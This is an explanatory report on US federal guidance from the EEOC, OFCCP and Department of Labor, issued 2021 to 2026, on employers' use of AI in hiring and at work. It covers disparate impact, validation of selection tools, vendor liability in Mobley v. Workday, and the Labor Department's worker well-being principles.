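# EEOC, Labor Department and OFCCP guidance to employers on AI, 2021 to 2026

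## The agencies, their powers and the 2023 executive order

Between 2021 and 2024, three parts of the United States government advised employers on using artificial intelligence (AI) at work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal laws against job discrimination. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), part of the Department of Labor, checks how companies with federal contracts treat workers and applicants. The Department of Labor as a whole has broader concerns, including wages, safety and job training. Most of what they published was guidance, which gives an agency's view of the law or of good practice but does not itself create legal duties. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for part of this work, but the EEOC had started on its own two years earlier. From January 2025 the government withdrew much of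 the material, but the discrimination statutes behind it stayed in force.

### Three bodies with different powers

The EEOC has the widest reach. Its *Know Your Rights* poster lists most private employers, state and local governments, educational institutions, unions and staffing agencies as covered. The main law the commission enforces is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Separate laws cover disability, age (for people 40 and over) and genetic information.

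An EEOC case normally begins when a worker or rejected applicant files a charge, which the OFCCP and EEOC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) defines as a signed, written complaint that asks an agency to remedy discrimination. Members of the commission can also file charges under federal regulations (*29 C.F.R. Part 1601*). This matters for AI because an applicant screened out by software may never learn that software was involved. EEOC staff investigate the charge and, if they find reasonable cause, try to negotiate a settlement, a step called conciliation. The commission can sue only if conciliation fails, according to an appeals court ruling reproduced by vLex. The EEOC cannot itself punish an employer for discrimination, but a court can order the employer to hire or reinstate people and pay lost wages. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added money damages for intentional discrimination,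 according to an EEOC question-and-answer document.

OFCCP covers only federal contractors, meaning companies with a federal contract or subcontract large enough to bring them under its rules. That is still a great many people. Contractors under its jurisdiction employed more than 20 percent of the workforce, according to three advocacy groups, the National Partnership for Women & Families, Equal Rights Advocates and The 75 Million Project, in *Legislative Recommendations for Anti-discrimination and Equal Employment Opportunity Requirements in Federal Contracting* (2026). During the years of the AI guidance the office enforced three authorities, which a Department of Labor release of January 2022 names:

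- Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025
- Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which protects workers with disabilities
- the Vietnam Era Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1974

Executive Order 11246 overlapped heavily with Title VII but also required contractors to collect and analyze data on their own workforces and take active steps against barriers to equal opportunity. The order used the term "affirmative action" for these duties, but it did not require preferences or quotas.

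The larger difference from the EEOC is how a case starts. OFCCP investigates complaints, but it can also pick a contractor for a compliance evaluation, an audit that needs no complaint. The audit opens with a letter listing the records the company must hand over. *The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs Releases New Guidance* explains that the office had revised this letter to cover AI and other automated systems used in recruiting, screening and hiring. If auditors find a violation, OFCCP seeks a settlement and can then bring an administrative complaint inside the Labor Department. The last resort is to cancel the company's contracts and bar it from new ones, which is a heavier threat than a lawsuit for a firm that depends on government work. OFCCP was weaker than the EEOC on compensatory damages, and under the memorandum the EEOC can ask it to hand over a case so that victims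 may recover them.

The wider Labor Department has enforcement powers over particular subjects. It enforces the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage and hours law, so it can pursue an employer whose monitoring software leaves working time unpaid. It also enforces workplace safety law, and its Civil Rights Center polices discrimination by organizations that receive the department's money. But no statute gives the department a general power over AI at work, so it could only recommend that ordinary private employers consult staff before buying an AI system, retrain people whose jobs the system replaced, or share the savings with them.

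### What counts as discrimination

American employment law recognizes two main forms of discrimination, and automated tools can produce either. One is disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination because of a protected trait. An employer that sets its software to reject everyone over 55 has committed disparate treatment, even though a machine carried out the instruction.

The other form does not require intent. It begins with adverse impact, which occurs when a selection tool passes one protected group at a substantially lower rate than another. A selection tool is any test, screen or software, with or without AI, that an employer uses to choose whom to hire, promote or dismiss. If a résumé screener passes 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 40/60, or about 67 percent, of the men's. The four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection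 Procedures, which the EEOC, the Labor Department and other agencies adopted in 1978, treats a rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

Under disparate-impact liability, an adverse impact of that size can be unlawful without proof of intent, but only if it is unjustified. Under Title VII, the employer can defend the screener by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer still loses if the challenger identifies an equally useful alternative with a smaller impact and the employer refuses to adopt it. The damages added in 1991 are for intentional discrimination, so a challenger who wins on disparate impact alone typically gets lost wages and a court order to change the practice.

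An employer defends its use of a selection tool by validating it, which means showing with evidence that the tool measures what the job requires. *Department of Labor Issues New Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm McCarter & English, describes the three methods in the Uniform Guidelines. Content validation shows that the test samples important parts of the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. Criterion-related validation uses data to show that scores predict or correlate with job performance. Construct validation requires evidence that the tool measures a characteristic, such as reasoning ability, that matters for doing the job well. A product's general reputation is not evidence under any of the three. These requirements can be a problem for buyers of AI, because a ranking model trained on a company's past hiring decisions may be very good at predicting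 whom recruiters liked, which is not evidence of who did the work well.

### How much force each kind of document has

Statutes bind employers directly, and regulations also bind them if Congress gave the agency power to make them. The EEOC's power to issue binding regulations varies by law, as the EEOC (2016) explained in a public bulletin. Congress authorized it to issue them under the age, disability and genetic information laws. Under Title VII, it can issue only "suitable procedural regulations" (U.S. Code, *Regulations; conformity of regulations with administrative procedure provisions*). The commission could therefore have proposed a binding rule on AI and disability, but not one on AI and race or sex, and it chose guidance for both.

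The EEOC's enforcement guidance and policy statements express its official position, and a majority of commissioners must approve them. Courts follow them only where they find the reasoning persuasive. What the agency calls resource documents, which include fact sheets and technical assistance, rank lower. Staff write them, and only the chair approves them. According to an EEOC page, they need neither a commission vote nor public comment because they make no new policy. The EEOC's two main AI documents were technical assistance.

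Title VII provides a good-faith defense for anyone who relied on a "written interpretation or opinion of the Commission". But the Code of Federal Regulations, in *Opinions—title VII* (2008), restricts that phrase to a short list of formal items, such as an opinion letter that the commission has approved. Technical assistance approved only by the chair is not such a letter, so an employer could follow the AI documents fully and still have no immunity if a court later found its software discriminatory.

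Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry defines an executive order as a directive from the president to executive branch officials, so an order does not directly bind private companies. Presidents usually reach companies through federal contracts. Agencies wrote the terms of Johnson's order into those contracts, and presidents of both parties have used this method. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a March 2026 order in which Trump required contract clauses against "racially discriminatory DEI activities" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Executive Order 14110 did not require contract clauses about AI in hiring.

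### The EEOC's 2021 initiative

EEOC Chair Charlotte Burrows announced the agency's Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness on October 28, 2021. The EEOC (2021) gave it five aims:

1. set up an internal working group to coordinate the effort
2. hold listening sessions with interested parties about algorithmic tools and their effects on employment
3. gather information on the adoption, design and impact of hiring and other employment technologies
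4. identify promising practices
5. issue technical assistance on algorithmic fairness and AI in employment decisions

Four of the five are about learning or organizing, and only the last would produce a document employers could apply. The agency had already held a public meeting on big data in the workplace in 2016 and trained its systemic investigators on AI in 2021.

Burrows told reporters that the aim was not to hold the technology back. In Nextgov's *EEOC Launches Initiative to Ensure AI Doesn’t Exacerbate Civil Rights Issues*, she said that employers receive more résumés than they can read and that she hoped they could benefit from the technology while protecting civil rights. She criticized the sales pitch that removing the human removes the bias, and warned that employers cannot simply take a vendor's word that a product complies with the law. She also argued that the Uniform Guidelines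 already applied to the new tools and that the agency would contribute by explaining how. Targeted job advertising, she said, may skew the pool before anyone applies, a problem that a test of selection rates can easily miss.

An archived EEOC page, *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative*, lists a listening session on disability in February 2022, another on recruiting and hiring that September, and an event on automated systems and discrimination in January 2023.

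### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

Biden signed the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. Employment takes up a small part of the text.

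Section 6, on workers, first called for two reports within 180 days, one from the Council of Economic Advisers on AI's effects on the labor market and one from the Secretary of Labor on how well agencies could support workers displaced by AI. Section 6(b) then directed the Secretary to consult other agencies and outside groups, including unions and workers, and to publish "principles and best practices" for employers within the same 180 days, which ended in late April 2024. These had to include specific steps and cover at least three subjects: job displacement and career opportunities; labor standards and job quality, including pay, health and safety; and employers' collection and use of data about their workers.

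The order did not require employers to follow the principles, which it described only as ones that "could be used" to reduce harm to employees' well-being. The heads of federal agencies had only to consider encouraging their adoption in agency programs. A neighboring paragraph is firmer because it rests on the Fair Labor Standards Act. It required the Secretary of Labor to issue guidance making clear that employers who use AI to monitor or augment work must still pay for all hours worked, as the Act requires.

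Section 7.3(a) of Biden's order, a single sentence, gave the Secretary of Labor 365 days to publish guidance for federal contractors on nondiscrimination in hiring that involves AI and "other technology-based hiring systems". It covers only hiring, not promotion, pay or dismissal. It doesn't mention OFCCP, but OFCCP was the natural office to write the guidance because it audits contractors. It published its guide in April 2024, six months early. The guide mattered in practice because OFCCP could already audit contractors, and the order did not add to that power. Under Section 13(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

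The order does not mention the EEOC. The closest provision, section 7.1, directed the Attorney General to have the Justice Department's civil rights chief convene the heads of federal civil rights offices to discuss, among other things, discrimination by automated systems. According to the Justice Department, the EEOC took part in the second of these meetings, on April 3, 2024. The commission had already published both of its main AI documents when Biden signed the order, so not all of the employment guidance resulted from it.

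### How the agencies worked together

On January 19, 2022, before the executive order, the EEOC and OFCCP launched the Hiring Initiative to Reimagine Equity (HIRE), a multi-year effort under Burrows and OFCCP Director Jenny Yang to find and remove barriers in recruitment. AI was one of several topics, but it was the main one at an online roundtable on September 13, 2022, which the agencies held under both HIRE and the EEOC's AI initiative. According to the EEOC's *READOUT* (2022), participants discussed résumé-reading algorithms and video interviews, and named poor internet access, targeted advertisements and unrepresentative data as possible barriers. Several stressed that applicants with disabilities need reasonable accommodation. The law firm NT Lakis (2022) was unimpressed, observing that HIRE had so far produced only four such roundtables.

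In April 2023, the heads of the EEOC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement on automated systems. *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* traced unlawful outcomes to three sources: skewed data, models too opaque for anyone to check, and designers who misunderstand where their product will be used. The agencies pledged to use their existing powers against such outcomes. The Labor Department joined a year later, along with four other departments, and Solicitor of Labor Seema Nanda signed for it. The Justice Department's copy of the new version, *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), is dated April 4, 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Discrimination Will Be Enforcement Target, Agencies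 Say* (2024) gives the same day for its release. The EEOC's copy (2024), under the same title, is dated April 3. A note on both the 2023 and 2024 versions disclaims any immediate legal effect and any new obligation.

The memorandum of understanding between the EEOC and OFCCP had more practical force and is much older. The agencies first agreed on one in 1970 and revised it repeatedly. The last revision, dated December 17, 2024, replaced a 2020 version to which the Justice Department was also a party, according to NT Lakis. It explicitly listed AI among the subjects on which each agency must share information at the other's request, normally within ten business days. A complaint to OFCCP that raised a Title VII issue counted as an EEOC charge from the day OFCCP received it. OFCCP would generally keep complaints alleging a pattern that affected a whole class of people, the kind a faulty screening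 tool is most likely to generate, and could send individual complaints to the EEOC. EEOC field staff were to consult OFCCP before recommending a commissioner's charge against a known contractor. On paper, an OFCCP audit of a company's hiring software could therefore contribute to an EEOC lawsuit. Five weeks after the revision, Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the basis for most of OFCCP's role in the arrangement.

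## What the EEOC and OFCCP told employers about AI and discrimination

The EEOC issued two main documents on AI. The first, dated May 12, 2022, covered disability, and the second, dated May 18, 2023, covered adverse impact on the groups that Title VII protects. OFCCP published its guide for federal contractors on April 29, 2024. None of the three made new law, but their guidance to employers differed, as the following example illustrates. Suppose an employer runs 400 applications through a résumé screener, which advances 100 of 200 men (50 percent) and 60 of 200 women (30 percent). The women's rate is 0.6 of the men's, well below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

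### Disability: one rejected applicant is enough

That ratio has no bearing on disability. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers employers with 15 or more workers, a rejected applicant can have a claim however well other disabled applicants did. The EEOC, in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022), described three common ways for an employer's software to break this law:

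- The employer fails to provide a reasonable accommodation, such as extra time or a different test format, that a person needs for a fair rating.
- The tool screens out someone who could do the job.
- The tool asks about health or disability before the employer has made a conditional job offer.

Screening out occurs when a disability lowers a person's performance on a selection criterion and they lose a job opportunity because of it. It is unlawful if the person can perform the essential functions of the job, with an accommodation where the law requires one. The EEOC gave the example of a blind applicant with an excellent memory who fails a video game memory test because they cannot see the screen. Employers usually defend a selection tool by showing that it has been validated, but that defense can fail for an individual. Evidence that the game measures memory accurately in most people does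 not show that it does so for this applicant.

In another example, a personality test may correctly predict that an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder would struggle with distractions in an ordinary office. But the employer might have to provide a quiet workstation or allow noise-cancelling headphones, and the test does not predict how well the applicant would work with either.

Vendors sometimes advertise tools as "bias-free". According to the EEOC, this typically means that someone compared average results across groups such as races or sexes and adjusted the tool to narrow the gaps. This method works poorly for disability, because the people running the comparison generally do not know which test subjects have a disability, and because each disability is different. The Uniform Guidelines do not cover disability, so meeting the four-fifths rule does not protect employers from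 disability discrimination claims.

The EEOC advised employers using résumé screeners to tell applicants what the software measures and how to ask for an alternative. An applicant need only say that a medical condition may affect the result, without mentioning the ADA or using the phrase "reasonable accommodation." The EEOC also suggested that employers ask the vendor whether any trait the tool measures correlates with a disability, and let people request reassessment after a poor score. It preferred tools that measure a necessary skill directly. If a job requires writing reports, for example, an employer takes a risk by rating applicants on how closely their personalities resemble those of its current report writers.

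Most of this second group of suggestions was optional. The accommodation itself was not, unless it would cause the employer significant difficulty or expense.

### Adverse impact: the screener under Title VII

The ratio of 0.6 matters under Title VII. In *Select Issues* (2023), the EEOC took the view that the Uniform Guidelines apply to any algorithmic tool that employers use to "make or inform" decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. A screener that only recommends candidates to a recruiter can therefore count as a selection tool.

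An employer following the document would compare the two selection rates and treat the ratio of 0.6 as possible evidence of discrimination against women. It would then have to justify the screener. The EEOC stressed that the screener must evaluate skills as they relate to the particular job, not just measure applicants' skills in general.

The commission's document did not cover intentional discrimination or the laws on age and disability. The commission also deliberately left out how to validate a tool, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 learned from the document that it had a problem, but had to go to the Uniform Guidelines to find out what evidence it needed to validate the tool.

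The most distinctive advice concerned less discriminatory alternatives, which can make an employer liable even if its tool is justified. Developing an algorithm can produce several versions that work about equally well. The EEOC warned that an employer may be liable if the developer considered a version with a smaller adverse impact and the employer did not adopt it. Suppose the screener's developer had tested a second version that predicted job performance just as well but had a ratio of 0.85. A rejected woman could then use the test records as evidence.

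An employer that finds an adverse impact while developing a tool can generally change the tool or choose another. Changing results afterward is riskier, because an attempt to avoid disparate-impact liability can itself become disparate treatment. In a footnote, the EEOC pointed employers to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern.

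### Why passing the four-fifths test is not a safe harbor

Suppose the employer adjusts the screener so that it advances 84 of the 200 women, or 42 percent. The ratio rises to 0.84, and the screener passes. With groups this small, chance could plausibly explain the remaining gap of eight percentage points. The gap is about 1.6 standard errors (a measure of how much such a gap varies by chance), below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance.

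If the same screener assesses 2,000 men and 2,000 women and each group's selection rate stays the same, the ratio is still 0.84, but the gap is about five standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. The screener also advances 160 fewer women than it would at the men's rate. The four-fifths rule gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't account for how many people the employer assessed.

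The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, published in the eCFR, treat a gap that passes the four-fifths rule as possible adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Such a gap may also indicate adverse impact if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying, because the people most affected are left out of the calculation. The rule can also flag a gap when there are too few applicants to support a conclusion. If a tool passes five of ten men and three of ten women, for example, the ratio is again 0.6, but the sample is too small to show adverse impact.

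The EEOC cited a 2005 appeals court ruling that passing the four-fifths rule does not prove there is no adverse impact, and a 2014 ruling that rejected the rule for a test with a large sample. It warned that it might not accept a pass as sufficient when someone files a charge. It therefore suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on the four-fifths rule or on statistical significance.

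The Guidelines also contain a "bottom line" rule that is more favorable to employers, which the EEOC did not mention in the 2023 document. Under this rule, agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job. If the employer interviews the 160 people whom the original screener advanced and hires 20 men and 18 women, the overall hiring rates are 10 percent for men and 9 percent for women, a ratio of 0.9. The agencies would then usually take no action over the screener, despite its own ratio of 0.6. But the eCFR text describes this as enforcement discretion, with exceptions, so a rejected applicant might still be able to sue.

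Law firms that advise employers questioned how much the 2023 document added. Constangy wrote in *EEOC reminds employers that Title VII applies to AI* that the document was no "breaking news", since the rules for other selection tools already applied to AI. Littler noted that the full commission had not voted on it. The EEOC had conceded both points in the document itself. Constangy was right about the basic rule, but the document's warning about rejected versions of an algorithm applied that rule more specifically than the 1978 text did.

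### What OFCCP required and what it recommended

OFCCP covered much of the same ground for federal contractors, but with more emphasis on records, because its auditors could ask for them. In OFCCP's *Artificial Intelligence and Equal Employment Opportunity for Federal Contractors*, the office separated existing legal obligations from "promising practices" that were "not expressly required". The main obligations were to:

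- keep the required records, including the criteria for résumé searches of both outside websites and internal databases
- give OFCCP the information it requests about AI systems
- make reasonable accommodations for applicants and employees with disabilities, unless this would cause undue hardship
- validate any selection tool that has an adverse impact by race, sex or ethnic group

For a contractor, a ratio of 0.6 triggers work that should be done and documented before anyone complains. An auditor could ask for the screener's effects by sex, evidence of its validity, and information about its design, and could ask whether anyone had tested alternatives. OFCCP's requirements also have a firmer legal basis, because it treated the Uniform Guidelines as a binding regulation, whereas for the EEOC they are guidance under Title VII.

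The office's example was a résumé scanner that rejects applicants with gaps in their employment. This may exclude people who took time off for the birth of a child or for medical treatment, and so have an adverse impact on women or people with disabilities. The EEOC had used nearly the same example in 2022, with a chatbot instead of a scanner. If a rule like this explains the ratio of 0.6, the contractor has to ask whether the job requires an unbroken work history. For many jobs that would be hard to prove, and dropping the rule would be easier than defending it. Dropping it could also help an applicant whose gap came from an illness, even if the ratio didn't improve.

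The optional practices were much more extensive. OFCCP recommended telling applicants and employees in advance that the contractor would use AI, what data the system would collect and how to correct that data. It said contractors should not rely solely on AI for employment decisions and should ensure "meaningful human oversight". It also advised them to monitor for adverse impact before, during and after use, consult employees about the system, and train the staff who run it.

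OFCCP also proposed many checks on vendors. For example, a contractor should be able to verify how the training data differ from its own applicant pool, whether it is using the version of the tool that the vendor validated, and whether the contract gives OFCCP access to the vendor's records.

Some of these checks are described as optional but are necessary in practice. Under the eCFR text, an employer can rely on someone else's study linking test scores to job performance only if its own job and the job studied involve substantially the same major work behaviors. A study of software engineers would not support using the screener to hire warehouse clerks. If a contractor never asked whom the vendor had studied and its own figures later showed an adverse impact, it might have no usable evidence that the screener's scores are linked to job performance.

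### Testing OFCCP's "must" list

OFCCP was less careful to separate duties from advice when it explained validation. It listed five things that contractors "must" do if an AI tool has an adverse impact, but the Uniform Guidelines support some of them better than others.

| What OFCCP said contractors must do | Nearest provision in the Uniform Guidelines | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| State the business needs behind the AI system | A report on a validation study should define its purpose and setting | Loose |
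| Analyze whether the tool is job-related | Employers should support the tool with one of three kinds of validation study | Close |
| Obtain the results of any bias assessment or fairness study | Buyers should make sure that the seller can supply evidence of validity; some users should study fairness | Partial |
| Conduct routine independent assessments for bias | Employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year | Routine, but not independent |
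| Explore less discriminatory alternatives | A validation study should include a search for suitable alternatives | Close |

The fourth item, independent assessments, goes furthest beyond the text of the Guidelines. Their provisions on adverse impact, validation and fairness do not require an assessor from outside the company, or even one independent of the hiring department. They do call for annual impact checks, with simpler record-keeping for employers with 100 or fewer employees. They also call for fairness studies, which test whether a group's lower scores correspond to lower job performance, but generally only from test developers and employers with many people in the same job, and only where a study is technically feasible. OFCCP appears, from the order of its endnotes, to have supported the demand for independent assessments by citing the Guidelines as a whole, not a particular section.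 A contractor whose own staff ran a competent annual check would have had a good argument against an auditor who insisted on an outside one.

The statement that contractors "must validate" is also too narrow. The eCFR text gives employers other options, including switching to a lawful procedure that eliminates the adverse impact. The contractor with the résumé screener could therefore replace it with such a procedure and avoid the study. OFCCP also listed the results of bias assessments both among the things contractors must obtain and among the optional checks on vendors, which left it unclear whether they were required.

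### Who answers for a bought tool

The EEOC and OFCCP agreed that using a vendor's tool did not relieve an employer of responsibility. The EEOC advised that an employer could be liable even if the vendor had wrongly assured it that the tool would cause no disparity. In its disability document, the EEOC added that if an applicant tells a testing company that a medical condition is making the test difficult, and the company ignores a request that the law requires it to meet, the employer is likely to be responsible even if it never heard of the problem. OFCCP told contractors that they could not delegate their obligations and that it did not endorse or certify products.

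The EEOC and OFCCP took different positions on whether an AI vendor might be liable as well as the employer. OFCCP stated that the laws it enforced "do not impose separate obligations on vendors". The EEOC argued in court that Title VII, the ADA and the federal age discrimination law can cover a vendor directly. These positions are compatible because OFCCP's authority covered federal contractors, while the statutes the EEOC enforces also name employment agencies and agents of employers.

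The EEOC made its argument in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software that thousands of employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time, once within 55 minutes. The EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), filed on April 9, took no position on whether the allegations were true. It argued only that, if they were, the law could apply to Workday in any of three ways.

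One of the EEOC's arguments was that Workday could qualify as an employment agency, because agencies have long reviewed applications, judged who is suitable and referred those people to employers, and Workday's software allegedly did the same. Workday objected that it did not recruit anyone, and that Microsoft does not become a tax preparer when someone calculates their taxes in Excel. The commission replied that an agency need not solicit applicants, and that Excel does not make decisions about anyone's taxes, whereas Workday's software allegedly rejected and advanced candidates by itself. The classification mattered because the Uniform Guidelines tell employment agencies to check the selection tools they design or administer for adverse impact, even if the employer has not asked them to.

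The EEOC also argued that Workday could be an indirect employer, meaning an organization that controls access to jobs with other employers. It relied on a 1973 case about a hospital that had kept a male nurse from female patients who wanted to employ him. Workday answered that its customers could leave at any time. The EEOC replied that the hospital's patients could too, and that what mattered was control over the applicant's access to the employer.

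The last theory was that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated some hiring decisions to it. Workday claimed that EEOC rules gave software vendors immunity, according to Lexis Legal News, and Mobley answered that vendors can be liable once they receive authority to act.

According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because the claim that it recruited candidates lacked support. She accepted that it could be an agent, since customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. This is a narrower basis for liability than the EEOC had sought, because it depends on how much of the decision an employer hands over. Lin also let stand a claim that the software uses gaps in employment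 history as a proxy, which could affect people with disabilities or illnesses, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Both agencies had given a similar example.

The case is still open. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed certification of classes that it said could include millions of applicants, and asked the court to decertify a group of more than 15,000 people pursuing the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) gives March 9, 2027 as the hearing date for both motions.

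## The Labor Department's principles for AI and worker well-being

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* contains the principles and best practices that Biden's executive order told the Secretary of Labor to write. It covers discrimination, as the EEOC and OFCCP documents do, but also ways that technology can harm workers while treating them all alike. For example, a scheduling system that gives everyone six hours' notice of a shift can harm workers, as can a camera that watches every desk.

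The Labor Department missed the order's late April 2024 deadline for both the principles and the best practices. It published eight one-sentence principles on May 16, according to National Law Review's *An Oxymoron or a Road Map?* In that first version, the department advised employers to "review and customize the best practices", although it had not yet written any. It added them on October 16, 2024, without changing the wording of the principles.

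### Which systems and decisions it covers

Many of the best practices apply to "worker-impacting AI", which the U.S. Department of Labor defined as AI with the potential to significantly affect workers. The definition includes AI that may:

- influence significant employment decisions
- monitor the workplace
- affect health or safety
- undermine workers' rights, including the right to organize
- significantly change what people do in their jobs or the conditions they work in

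The term "significant employment decisions" covers hiring, job assignment, promotion, pay, scheduling, performance standards, discipline, dismissal and any other decision that affects the terms and conditions of employment.

By comparison, the order's instruction on federal contractors covered only hiring, and the EEOC's 2023 document concerned selection tools. Hotel software that assigns a housekeeper's next room is worker-impacting AI if it significantly changes the work, even though it doesn't select anyone for a job. A chatbot that takes on half of a claims clerk's tasks also qualifies. The definition has no numerical threshold, so employers have to judge when an effect is significant.

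### The eight principles

The department called worker input its "North Star". It said workers and their representatives should have a genuine say in AI systems, from design through oversight, and employers with unionized workers should bargain in good faith over AI and electronic monitoring. For some uses of AI, this bargaining was already a legal duty, because the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, requires good-faith bargaining over pay, hours and working conditions.

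The principle on ethical development is mainly for companies that build AI systems. The department recommended that they assess the impact of AI that affects workers, have independent auditors examine it, and publish the results in an accessible form. The assessments should cover error rates, risks of discrimination, accessibility and harm to job quality. Such a report would help an employer judge whether a vendor's résumé screener is fair. The department also recommended good-quality jobs for the people who review and refine training data, including those abroad.

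Under the principle on governance and human oversight, employers should set up a body that answers to leadership, takes input from workers and coordinates the use of AI across departments. They should also arrange regular independent audits and publish information on their evaluations of rights and safety.

For transparency, the Labor Department advises employers to tell workers and job seekers, before an AI system is in use, what it is for and whether it will monitor them, direct their work or inform decisions about them. Where feasible, people should be able to see and correct the data behind a significant decision.

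The principle on labor and employment rights mixes law with advice. Under this principle, employers should not use AI to detect union organizing, and should avoid a system if they cannot sufficiently reduce its risks to health and safety. They should also audit AI for adverse impact before using it and publish the results. The Uniform Guidelines call for impact checks but not for publishing them. Employers have a strong reason not to follow the advice to publish, because publishing a bad result could give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

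On job quality, the department suggested testing systems on a small scale first, limiting electronic monitoring to the least invasive means, and ensuring that scheduling software does not make shifts more erratic. It was more hesitant about sharing financial gains. Acting Secretary Julie Su wrote in her introduction that workers "should share in the benefits" of AI, but the corresponding best practice is only that employers whose productivity or profits rise "can consider" how to share the gains, for example through higher wages or shorter hours without loss of pay.

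If AI threatens people's jobs, the department said, employers should train them to work with it before they are displaced, and prioritize retraining displaced workers for other jobs in the organization "whenever feasible". It gave no advice on severance pay or how much notice to give before a layoff.

Finally, employers should collect only the worker data they need for a legitimate and defined business purpose. They should not share it outside the business and its agents without the worker's freely given, informed and specific consent, unless the law requires them to. The consent requirement appears to cover sharing data with AI auditors, so it could hinder the independent audits that the department also recommended.

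### What a document can do without binding anyone

According to its disclaimer, the document "does not require compliance with the principles described herein". The department also said in the introduction that an employer can commit to the principles without adopting any of the best practices. A worker therefore cannot sue an employer simply for ignoring the document.

The principles can still be useful as a source of terms that others can make binding. A union can propose the notice and appeal procedures as contract clauses, and the department noted that some unions had already won a right to advance notice of new technology. A company buying software can require an impact assessment as a condition of purchase, and legislators can borrow the definitions.

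Some of the practices in the document restate existing law, so they are mandatory despite the disclaimer. The department generally used "must" for legal duties and "should" for good practice, but not always. For example, it wrote that employers "should not" use AI to reduce wages or breaks that workers are legally due, although the law already prohibits this. OFCCP made the opposite mistake when it listed independent bias assessments among the things contractors "must" do.

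### Related documents on pay and disability

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (2024) is a bulletin on how existing law applies to AI. The department's Wage and Hour Division sent it to field staff on April 29, 2024, the day OFCCP published its guide. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, employers must pay for all hours worked, even if software that counts keystrokes labels some of them "idle". A system that automatically deducts a 30-minute meal break can underpay an employee who works through the break. A location tracker that starts the clock at a building site may miss the time a worker spent collecting tools on the way. If an algorithm changes pay rates during the week, the employer must still base overtime on the week's average rate. Someone who earns $900 at varying rates over 45 hours has a regular rate of $20, so the employer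 owes an extra $10 for each of the five hours above 40, or $50. The bulletin also covers AI that is said to detect lies from a person's voice or facial expressions, which a 1988 law on lie detectors generally bars private employers from using.

The AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework of September 24, 2024 has even less official weight than the principles. It offers employers practices, goals and sample activities in ten areas, to help them use AI in hiring without shutting out disabled applicants. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor announces framework to help employers promote inclusive hiring*, the department's disability office funded the work, and the framework builds on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. But the Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology (PEAT), which a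 private company manages, published it. Littler pointed out that, according to PEAT's website, PEAT's material does not necessarily reflect the department's views and has no federal endorsement.

### Who decides a dismissal

Suppose software in a warehouse tracks how fast each person works and recommends dismissing one of them. Under the October 2024 best practices, the employer should not rely solely on the software. A manager trained to interpret its output should review the case. If the recommendation is a principal basis for the decision, the worker should get a plain-language explanation of the software's role and the data behind it. The worker should also be able to appeal to a human and have a wrong decision corrected.

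All of this is good practice, but the federal discrimination laws do not require any of it. OFCCP also recommended "meaningful human oversight" but listed it as optional. The law regulates the reason for the dismissal and its effects. If the software recommends dismissing women at a substantially higher rate than men, Title VII may require the employer to justify using it. If a disability slowed the worker down, the employer may have owed them an accommodation. The Labor Department's bulletin explained that if the score fell because the worker took breaks to pump breast milk or took leave under the Family and Medical Leave Act, penalizing them for it is illegal.

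A manager's approval does not make any of these dismissals lawful. But an employer does not break federal discrimination law merely by letting software dismiss someone with no human involved. Human review is still useful, because a manager who asks why the score fell may discover the protected leave in time. The bulletin recommends oversight for this reason, and warns that an error in an automated system can lead to violations across a whole workforce.

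### Objections from both sides

Employers' lawyers objected to how the department developed the best practices. Writing for Littler in *DOL Issues Guidance on AI and Worker Well-Being Best Practices*, Wang, Kelley and Young argued that the document did not reflect employers' input on how organizations actually use AI, and that employers had no opportunity to give direct feedback on it. The department said that employers and developers contributed alongside workers, unions and researchers, and that the public could attend listening sessions. Both accounts could be true, since employers may have spoken at a session without seeing a draft, and the department did not mention opening a draft for comment.

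Wang and colleagues recommended that employers adopt the usable parts of the document, particularly consulting workers and auditing AI used in employment decisions, because this might help when binding laws arrive.

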